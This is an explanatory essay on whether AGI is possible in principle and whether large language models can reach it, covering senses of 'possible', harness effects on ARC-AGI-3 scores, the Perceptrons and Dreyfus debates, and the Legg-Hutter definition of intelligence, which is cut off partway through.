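# Whether AGI is possible in principle, and whether large language models can become it

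## What do "AGI", "architecture" and "possible" mean in this debate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would match people across the whole range of mental work, unlike a chess program or a route planner, which does one job. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can become AGI. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued for much longer about whether any machine could. People often confuse the two questions, usually when they say that "LLMs are a dead end."

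That sentence can mean that LLMs will not become AGI, that no machine that learns from data will, or that no machine of any kind will. The best-known people who say it mean the first, which is the narrowest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the sentence at the head of *Richard Sutton*, his interview with Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (methods by which a system learns from rewards, by trial and error). Sutton thinks that LLMs start in the wrong place. But near the end of the interview he predicts that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and go on to superintelligence, and that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is "inevitable".

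Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in late 2025, holds a similar pair of views. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he considers LLMs a dead end on the path to AGI, and AGI itself years away. He dislikes the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too, but he is trying to build human-level intelligence, which suggests he thinks it is possible. His new company raised a reported $1bn in its first funding round, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026).

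Press coverage of one of LeCun's arguments shows how the meaning shifts. He argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this accurately in its headline, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. In Vietnam, CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* had a headline about language models, followed immediately by a line in which LeCun calls it impossible for a coming superintelligence to surpass humans. The headline of Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* left out language models and said that the "godfather of AI" rejects the possibility of AI as intelligent as humans, but the article claims only that making LLMs bigger may not be enough.

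*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mentions commentators who hold the widest view, that no one will ever reach AGI. That view needs a separate argument, because objections to LLMs don't establish it.

As a working definition, AGI is an artificial system with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence, able to take up nearly any mental task that people can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. This leaves open how anyone builds the system, how it learns and whether it has experiences. There are many rival definitions, and the choice between them can change the answer. Voss concedes at the start of *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* that whether his title is true depends on what "AGI" means.

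### How a large language model works

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, engineers choose a vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and give each token a number. A program then splits any text into tokens from this vocabulary; "tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer". The network converts each number into a long list of values, called an embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic on such lists.

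The training task is to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model should give "bread" a much higher probability than "rocks" as the next token after "I like to eat". During training, the text itself supplies the correct next token. The penalty at each position is −log p(actual next token), which is close to zero when the network gave that token a probability near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. An algorithm slightly adjusts all the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this over the whole training text, which for a typical LLM is about 20 trillion tokens, according to LeCun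 as reported by IT之家.

Most LLMs are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design it. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier positions to each position, in proportions that depend on the text. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately and passes it to the next layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and takes in about a thousand tokens at a time.

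To produce text, a program runs the network once through all its layers, picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Every token therefore gets the same number of layers of computation, whether it completes "two plus two is" or the decisive line of a proof. A plain transformer can carry out a longer sequence of steps only by producing more tokens, each of which becomes input to the next pass. The parameters normally don't change after training, so anything the model learns during a conversation is held only in the text of that conversation and is lost when the text is removed.

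### Three things that people call "an LLM"

The last few paragraphs describe a network trained on text alone. Current products contain the same kind of network after further training, much of it reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the company's September 2026 flagship as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research. Such a model usually runs inside an agent system, a program that gives it tools, keeps a memory for it and feeds it the results of its actions.

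Sutton and Patel disagree for part of their interview about which of these they are discussing. Sutton objects that an LLM has no goal, because it predicts what a person would say and in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say. This seems accurate as a description of the text-trained network. Patel replies that the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton grants that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out mathematical consequences by computation but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. He adds that researchers who start from human knowledge have, in practice, always lost to those who let systems learn from experience. This last argument is a forecast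 about which research programme will win, and the evidence for it is quite different from the evidence for his claim about what LLMs lack.

The system surrounding a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A program called a harness passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about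 a sixth as much output.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found the same kind of gap in a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. With reasoning effort set to "none", the scores are 35.2% and 96.7%. The highest score of any run, 99.9%, also came from the harness that preserves reasoning.

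It is unclear which of these scores should count as the score of "the LLM". ARC Prize publishes both, as answers to different questions, and holds that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. It also tested Astra in a third setup, where the model could run its own code. Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a patrol solver for a single game, and ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools jointly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was widely repeated, although the two figures came from different harnesses, and admits that the site's own launch coverage had printed it.

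So "an LLM cannot learn an unfamiliar game" may be false of an agent system and still describe a real limit of the network inside it. People who agree on every score can still disagree about whether the system has learned. A critic who shares Sutton's view would say that a model that keeps good notes has not learned anything, because the game did not change its parameters. A defender would ask why it matters where the learning is stored if the system wins.

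### Architecture, training, data and the rest

"Architecture" causes similar trouble, because people use it for the whole approach. Strictly, it means the structure of the computation, including how many layers there are, what each one does and how they connect. The training method is the procedure that sets the parameters, the data are what that procedure runs on, and the harness is the surrounding system, including tools and memory. Engineers can change any of these without changing the others. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses attention over the whole text in only a quarter of its layers and a different, recurrent design in the rest, and people still call it an LLM. Transformers can also process images and sound.

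Arguments against LLMs usually bear on one of these parts. LeCun's point about text alone concerns data, so it would not apply to a transformer trained on video. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". That claim is about scaling alone, and it leaves open what an LLM with some addition could do. Patel summarizes Sutton as saying that we need "some new architecture" that can learn on the job. That may be right, but current models stop learning after release because their developers stop training them, and it is not obvious whether the remedy is a new architecture or a new way of training the old one. "Route" is a handy word for an architecture, training method and data taken together.

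### Five senses of "possible"

People also use "possible" in at least five senses. They form a ladder, on which each step asks for more than the one before.

1. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A triangle with four sides fails here, and no budget will help.
2. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whatever the cost. Getting home from work faster than light involves no contradiction, but physics forbids it.
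3. It is tractable if the cost of computing it grows acceptably with the size of the problem, usually as a polynomial (n², say, rather than 2ⁿ). A courier who wants the shortest round through 25 addresses could compare every possible order. No law of nature stands in the way. But there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need some 490 million years. One more address would multiply that by 26.
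4. It is feasible if people could do it with the knowledge, data, money and time they could have. Putting the name of everyone who lived in Rome in the year 100 into alphabetical order is an easy computation, and nobody has the names.
5. It is likely by a given date if, well, it will probably have happened by then. A family could clear its attic by Sunday. It probably won't.

Each example after the triangle passes every earlier step but fails its own, so passing one step doesn't guarantee passing the next. "AGI is possible in principle" is a claim about only the first two steps. Sutton is confident that researchers will eventually reach AGI but gives no date, which is a claim about the fourth step. LeCun's "years away" is about the fifth. These claims are compatible with each other and with the claim that LLMs will not reach AGI.

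Something that is impossible in one sense is usually impossible in the stricter senses too. If logic rules out a system, for example, nobody will build it by 2035. Tractability is an exception because it describes how the computation required grows across a whole family of problems, so an intractable problem may still be solvable in individual cases. No known method for finding a courier's shortest round stays fast for every set of addresses as the number grows, but good software can quickly find the shortest round through 25 addresses without comparing every order. A proof that a general problem is intractable therefore does not show, without further argument, that nobody can build a particular system.

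### Scope and sense together

Impossibility claims also differ in how many AI methods they rule out. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* pictures AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks at the root in the 1950s, modern deep learning branching off around 2010, transformers in 2017 and chain of thought in 2024. The meaning of "AGI needs a new paradigm" therefore depends on how far back the new branch has to start. LeCun and Gary Marcus, both prominent critics of LLMs, don't rule out AGI in machines. According to the blog, LeCun would go back past the transformer but stay within deep learning, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

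The same post disputes the popular argument that AGI is too far off to worry about because LLMs can never be AGI. That argument draws a conclusion about every route to AGI from a premise about only one, and it confuses whether something is possible with how soon it will happen.

The table below has a row for each scope and a column for each sense of "possible". Logic and physics share a column because both concern what is possible at any cost. A claim in one cell implies the claims in the cells above it and, apart from the problem with tractability, those to its right. It never implies the claims below it or to its left. Sutton's and LeCun's claims belong in the top row, though neither is very definite about the column. Kiến Thức's headline presented LeCun's claim as one from the bottom row.

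| Scope | Ruled out by logic or physics | Intractable | Not feasible | Unlikely by a given date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One architecture or route (LLMs, say) | No LLM of any size can be AGI | An LLM can be AGI only at a cost that explodes as tasks grow | People cannot get the data, chips or money to take LLMs that far | No LLM will be AGI by 2035 |
| All machine learning | No machine that learns from data can be AGI | No learning method reaches AGI at an acceptable cost | Learning could produce AGI, but people will never have the means | No learning machine will be AGI by 2035 |
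| All machines | No machine can be AGI | Every way of computing what AGI requires has an exploding cost | People will never have the means to build AGI by any route | No machine will be AGI by 2035 |

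## Why does the failure of one route not settle whether AGI is possible?

A proof that no LLM of any size can be AGI would not settle anything in the lower rows of that table, because "no system of type A can be AGI" does not entail "no system can be AGI". Similarly, "no penguin can fly" does not entail "no bird can fly".

Let A(x) mean that x is a system of type A, and G(x) that x is AGI. The premise is ∀x (A(x) → ¬G(x)) and the conclusion is ∀x ¬G(x). If an AGI of some other type is possible, the premise could be true and the conclusion false.

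This holds even when the premise is a theorem. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only an unmarked ruler and a pair of compasses. But two marks on the ruler make it possible, as ancient Greek geometers knew. Wantzel's proof depends on which points can be constructed with the two permitted tools, and marking the ruler allows more points to be constructed.

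### Two premises that would close the gap

If every AGI must be of type A, then a proof that type A cannot be AGI also proves that AGI is impossible. For example, if every AGI had to learn from data, a proof that no learning machine can be AGI would show that no machine can. The same argument about LLMs would need the premise that every AGI must be a network trained to predict tokens. That premise looks hopeless, and hardly anybody believes it, least of all the people who call LLMs a dead end.

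The inference also becomes valid if the proof about type A uses only properties that all machines share. Suppose an inventor tries to build a perpetual-motion machine from a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that this side always seems heavier. The wheel stops, and he finds that a hinge has jammed. That flaw is specific to his wheel, and a rival can fit a better hinge. The law of conservation of energy, however, rules out every such machine. A machine that returns to its starting state after each turn cannot have given out more energy than it took in, and friction always takes some, so without a supply of energy it will stop. This argument doesn't depend on hinges or weights, so it applies equally to magnets, waterwheels and designs that nobody has drawn yet. A patent examiner can therefore reject a new design without finding a specific fault in it.

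How widely an argument against LLMs applies depends on which property of LLMs it relies on. If the objection is that a model's parameters stay fixed after release, it applies to every system with fixed parameters, whether or not it is an LLM, but not to an LLM that keeps learning. An argument from the limits of digital computers would apply to nearly everything now being built, including LeCun's alternative to LLMs. Most theorems about transformers depend on details of the transformer's design. Some philosophers and mathematicians have made arguments meant to apply to all machines, and if those worked, they would need no extra premise to count against AGI in general.

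### What one failure does to the odds

The failure of one route doesn't prove that AGI is impossible, but it can reasonably make people less confident in the other routes. A little arithmetic shows how much less, though the numbers here are only illustrations, not estimates about real AI research.

Suppose there are two routes. Route A works, meaning that it can produce AGI, with probability 0.4, and route B with probability 0.5. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is

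1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7

If somebody then rules out A, the probability that B works is still 0.5, so the chance of reaching AGI by one of these routes drops from 0.7 to 0.5.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. Real routes share chips, funders and ideas. LeCun's relies on deep learning, as LLMs do, so a defect in deep learning as a whole would sink both. Let there be a shared obstacle, with probability 0.3, that blocks both routes. If it is absent, A works with probability 4/7 and B with probability 5/7, independently of each other. These fractions keep each route's overall chance where it was (0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 and 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5). But the routes now tend to fail together, and the probability that at least one works falls to

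0.7 × (1 − 3/7 × 2/7) ≈ 0.61

Suppose people see A fail and don't know why. A had a 0.6 chance of failing. Half of that came from the shared obstacle (0.3) and half from cases where the obstacle is absent and A fails anyway (0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3). So the probability that the obstacle exists is now 0.5, and the probability that B works is 0.5 × 5/7, or about 0.36.

If engineers instead trace the failure to a flaw specific to A that was equally likely whether or not the obstacle exists, they have learned nothing about the obstacle, and their estimate for B stays at 0.5.

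| What people learn about A | Probability of the shared obstacle | Probability that B works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A failed, and nobody knows why | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| A failed because of a flaw peculiar to A | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A failed because of the shared obstacle | 1 | 0 |

A's failure can therefore have no bearing on B or rule it out, depending on the cause. Failures of different routes are stronger evidence of a shared obstacle than a single failure is. If A and B both fail without explanation, the probability of the shared obstacle rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 6/49), about 0.78, which is reason to doubt a third route too. But if ten versions of A all fail because of the same flaw, they provide little more evidence about B than one failure does.

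People also make the reverse mistake of inferring from "some machine can be AGI" that some LLM can be, or that at least one route on today's list will work. In the example, a proof that at least one of the two routes works would raise the probability that A works from 0.4 to about 0.65 (0.4 / 0.61), so A would still have more than one chance in three of failing. The probability would rise less if the proof allowed for routes that nobody has thought of. Arguments that AGI is possible in principle usually allow for such routes, because they don't specify which machine would be AGI.

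### Two routes from the 1950s

The early history of AI has examples of both mistakes, because researchers pursued two rival routes from the start. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe them as two schools. One had computers manipulate symbols, drew on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated networks of neurons, drew on statistics and took learning as its model. Each school met a famous critique, and people came to treat both critiques as settling broader questions than the ones they addressed.

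The critique of neural networks was *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in symbolic AI at MIT. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron, a machine built around a threshold unit, in 1957. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training rule adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer whenever the unit gives a wrong one. If any set of weights gets all the training examples right, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

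For some tasks no such weights exist. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ computes XOR. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

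Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights meet all the conditions, and no training method can find them.

Three units in two layers are enough, however. The first hidden unit, h₁, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and the second, h₂, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1, but not both.

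| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of this was already known in 1969, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute every logical function, including XOR.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

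Minsky and Papert's theorems went well beyond XOR. The perceptrons in the book have a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in a picture, and a single threshold unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. One task was parity, which means deciding whether the number of black points is odd. (XOR is parity for two points.) Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the picture. Another task was to decide whether a figure is all in one piece. They proved that if the number of points per detector has any fixed limit, the machine will fail on large enough pictures. These results were damaging because the perceptron's appeal was that many small, local observations might add up to a judgement about the whole. The theorems are correct, and later networks did not refute them.

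They had no such theorem about networks with more layers of learning units. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to these networks would prove "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

It was understandable, because nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. The training examples include the right answer for the output unit but not for the hidden units, so Rosenblatt's rule has no target for the hidden ones. And because a threshold unit jumps straight from 0 to 1, a small change to a weight usually makes no difference to the output, so the trainer can't tell which way to change it.

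Backpropagation solved both problems well enough. Several people had worked out versions of it earlier, but it caught on in 1986 through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the unit's weighted inputs. Now every small change to a weight changes the output slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the effect. Take a network with one output y, a target t and an error of ½(y − t)². The program first computes a correction signal for the output unit, and from that a signal for each hidden unit j:

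δ_out = (y − t) × y(1 − y)

δ_j = δ_out × v_j × h_j(1 − h_j)

Here h_j is what the hidden unit produced and v_j is the weight connecting it to the output unit. The program then changes the weight from input x_i to hidden unit j by −η × δ_j × x_i, where η is a small number that sets the step size. Every hidden unit gets its own correction, although nobody has specified what it should produce. With more layers, the program repeats the second step, working backwards from the output.

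A small network can learn XOR in this way. It occasionally gets stuck with bad weights, and backpropagation has no general guarantee like the one for Rosenblatt's rule. Minsky and Papert had doubted that the guarantee would carry over to more layers, and they were largely right. But they were wrong to think that adding layers would be unproductive, since engineers now use backpropagation to train LLMs.

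It is harder to say how much harm the book did. In the popular account, it persuaded people that neural networks were hopeless and ended research on them for more than a decade. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how that account arose. The "official" reading of the debate was that neural networks could not progress further and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this reading was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, which was becoming an institution with its own funding and hierarchy. He also argues that researchers had considerable room to interpret the debate differently. The official history changed again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

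Papert (1988), who admits that he is not a neutral observer, mocks the standard story as a fairytale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial, in which he has a part. Some work on neural networks continued through the 1970s, and the computers of the time were far too slow for large networks, so the book can't have been the only cause of the decline. Whatever caused it, a theorem about machines with one layer of learning units was not a reason to dismiss networks with more layers.

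### Hubert Dreyfus and symbolic AI

Dreyfus (1965) criticized symbolic AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had an early success, followed by large claims and then a standstill. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written a chess program that their admirers talked about as if it were nearly a master. In its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without producing a system that translated well.

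Dreyfus also proposed a common cause for the failures. He thought people notice what matters in a situation without checking everything, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it. A program of that time needed everything spelled out. For instance, a word's meaning depends on its context, but that context is made up of other words whose meanings also depend on context, so a program that has to settle each meaning before it can settle any other gets stuck in a loop. Proposing a common cause is a reasonable way to argue from repeated failure. But the programs in all four fields had a lot in common, so their failures were much closer to several failures of route A than to separate failures of A and B.

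Dreyfus turned the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which set out four assumptions that he thought sustained symbolic AI.

| Assumption | What it claims | Dreyfus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain processes information with something like on/off switches | Nerve cells add up graded signals, so the brain looks more like an analogue device |
| Psychological | The mind works on bits of information according to formal rules | Applying a rule would take a further rule, and so on without end |
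| Epistemological | Whatever people can understand, they can express in formal rules | The right rule depends on the context, and a program needs yet another rule to recognise the context |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are independent of one another | What counts as a relevant fact depends on people's needs and situation |

Dreyfus illustrates the problem with context using a knife, whose meaning depends on whether the setting is domestic, medical or a fight. To recognise the setting, a program has to pick out the features that matter, but which features matter depends on a wider setting, which it has to recognise too. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they are always in some situation already, with a body and needs that make only some things matter to them.

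In his 1972 book, Dreyfus had no doubt that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, "would be intelligent", but he thought building one was not feasible given the physics, chemistry and neurophysiology of the day. He was therefore optimistic about AGI in principle, though pessimistic about what people could do at the time. He had already taken this view in the summary of his 1965 paper, where he wrote that the areas out of reach must await computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype.

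Dreyfus also treated neural networks separately. He argued that if the brain turned out to be a large array of randomly connected neurons, like a perceptron, this would not support Simon's or Minsky's approach, because a program that simulates such an array is not a "heuristic program", their term for one that solves problems by rules of thumb. He doubted that a computer could start out like a child and learn its way to intelligence, but he said that this question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of his time, and that his target was the attempt to program adult intelligence directly.

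More than thirty years later, in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) discussed researchers who had taken objections like his seriously and tried to build systems without detailed inner models of the world. (Martin Heidegger was one of the philosophers he had relied on.) He thought they had failed too, but he also discussed how to fix their approach. He saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of brain activity, though he expected a machine based on them would also need a body and motives much like ours.

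Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" where his arguments were about symbolic programs. In his 1972 book he concludes that the human way of being in a situation is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". "Unprogrammable in principle" sounds like a claim about all programs, but "using presently conceivable techniques" limits it to the ones people could then imagine. Elsewhere he grants that a digital computer could in principle calculate the physical and chemical processes in the brain, which makes it hard to see what digital computers as such are missing.

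The difference matters now because LLMs run on digital computers. Dreyfus put translation between natural languages among the activities for which there was no kind of program, yet LLMs translate well. That seems a fair point against him. It also seems fair to reply that nobody wrote the rules an LLM uses to translate, and that LLMs belong to the family of networks he had distinguished from the programs he was criticizing. His case against writing out the rules of intelligence by hand has held up much better than his claims about digital machines.

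Papert objected to this kind of overreach in a 1968 reply to Dreyfus, which Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reproduces. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how a particular algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Concluding that every route to AGI must fail because one did is the same mistake. A year later, Papert published the book that others would cite as proof that neural networks were hopeless.

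Readers took Dreyfus to be claiming more than he was. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs of the day. A program later beat him, and in *Future Shock* the writer Alvin Toffler took him to mean that no computer would ever play amateur chess. Dreyfus corrected this in a note in 1972. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quoted the sentence right after remarking that many philosophical arguments against AI had failed, though it granted that the sentence was true when he wrote it.

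### Alchemy, and Simon's twenty years

The alchemy in Dreyfus's title illustrates both mistakes. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and failed because chemistry rearranges atoms without changing their nuclei. Physicists later found that nuclear reactions can do it. So it would have been wrong to conclude from the alchemists' failure that lead can never become gold, or to assume that because it can, better ovens would eventually do it.

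Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy to criticize its methods. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an influential collection of AI papers in 1963, had argued that there was no reason to think computers would never reach human intelligence, since nobody had proved that an insurmountable barrier existed. They took this as encouragement to continue in the same direction. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote their argument as that of a fifteenth-century alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone, and he had to change little. The alchemist would have been right that nothing rules out turning base metals into gold, but that had no bearing on whether his methods could do it.

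Simon is the best-known case of this optimism. In a 1957 talk he said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. In 1965 he went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", as quoted by RealClearHistory. AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, attributes the quotation to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted several other computer scientists who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years.

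These were able researchers, and Simon later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of early forecasts, suggests that some researchers were optimistic partly because they expected it to be fairly easy to discover how the human mind works. If that had been true, copying the mind into a program might have been quick. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that all intelligent behaviour lies on one continuum, so that any progress is progress towards the whole. He compared the optimists to a man inching up the last branches of a tree on his way to the moon.

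A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. His forecast for all human work ran out in 1985. It combined three claims: that machines can do any work people do, that the programs he knew how to write were the way to get there, and that twenty years would be enough. The failure shows that at least one of these was wrong, but not which one. RealClearHistory suggests that only the timing may have been wrong. That seems too kind, because the systems that later learned to translate and hold conversations came mostly from the other school. But anyone who concluded in 1985 that the whole project was finished would have done so a year before backpropagation caught on.

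### Why these cases don't show that AGI will arrive

One counterexample is enough to show that an inference is invalid. The history of neural networks provides a good one, in which a true theorem about one kind of network was accompanied by a false guess about the other kinds. But such cases, however many there are, would not prove that AGI is possible, let alone that anybody will build it. They show only that one argument for pessimism is bad, and other arguments for pessimism may be better.

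We also know how these cases ended, and people retell them because the endings are surprising. Perpetual motion also began with failed designs, each with its own flaw, and inventors who were sure the next one would work, but the pessimists were right about every design anyone would ever try. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that experts once dismissed and how each turned out, so we can't estimate the odds of AGI from a few famous comebacks.

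Backpropagation made it possible to train networks with hidden layers, and decades of further work turned some of those networks into LLMs. This counts against the view that such networks were sterile, but their revival has not produced AGI. Researchers still disagree about whether the same route leads there, including LeCun, who worked on neural networks when they were out of fashion.

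## Can AGI be defined without saying how it is built?

If "AGI" meant "a symbolic program with the breadth of a human mind", the failure of symbolic AI would by definition have been the failure of AGI. Anyone who thinks that one method could fail to produce AGI and another could succeed needs a definition that doesn't specify the method.

Most definitions of AGI don't specify how it is built. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could be a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or something nobody has thought of. People define AGI this way partly because nobody knew which mechanism would work, and partly because those who hope for AGI or fear it mostly care about what it would do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also wanted to measure people, dogs, flies,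 robots and chatbots on one scale, and a definition tied to particular senses, goals or hardware would have left some of them out.

### One function, several mechanisms

The case for defining a mind by what it does draws heavily on an argument about pain. In the 1960s many philosophers thought that each mental state was identical to a brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that octopuses surely feel pain too, though their nervous systems are very different from ours, and that the same might be true of creatures from other planets. If pain were a brain state, all these creatures would have to share one physical state whenever they were in pain. Putnam thought it more plausible that their states play the same role: injury causes the state, and the state makes the animal try to get away. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, because physically different systems can realise, or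 embody, the same mental state.

Putnam later abandoned the theory of mind he built on this argument, and philosophers still dispute whether an octopus's pain is the same state as ours. Definitions of AGI concern abilities, so they require only the weaker, uncontroversial claim that two very different mechanisms can have the same ability.

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and this distinction is useful here. Multiplication, for example, can be explained at all three levels.

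| Marr's level | What it describes | Multiplying 13 by 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system works out, and why | The product, 312 |
| Algorithmic | The steps and the notation it uses | Long multiplication, or halving and doubling |
| Implementation | The physical thing that carries out the steps | Pencil and paper, gears or transistors |

One way to multiply 13 by 24 is to halve 13 repeatedly, ignoring remainders, until it reaches 1, and to double 24 the same number of times. This gives two lists: 13, 6, 3, 1 and 24, 48, 96, 192. Adding the numbers in the second list that are paired with odd numbers in the first gives 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. Someone who knows only long multiplication might not recognise this as multiplication, but it gives the correct product for any two positive whole numbers.

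Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do (Marr's computational level), whereas "LLM" refers to a kind of mechanism, mostly at the algorithmic level. Whether an LLM can be AGI is therefore an empirical question, and multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same capability, doesn't answer it.

### Reward in every computable environment

The most ambitious definition of this kind is a formula by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward for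 each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
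- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.

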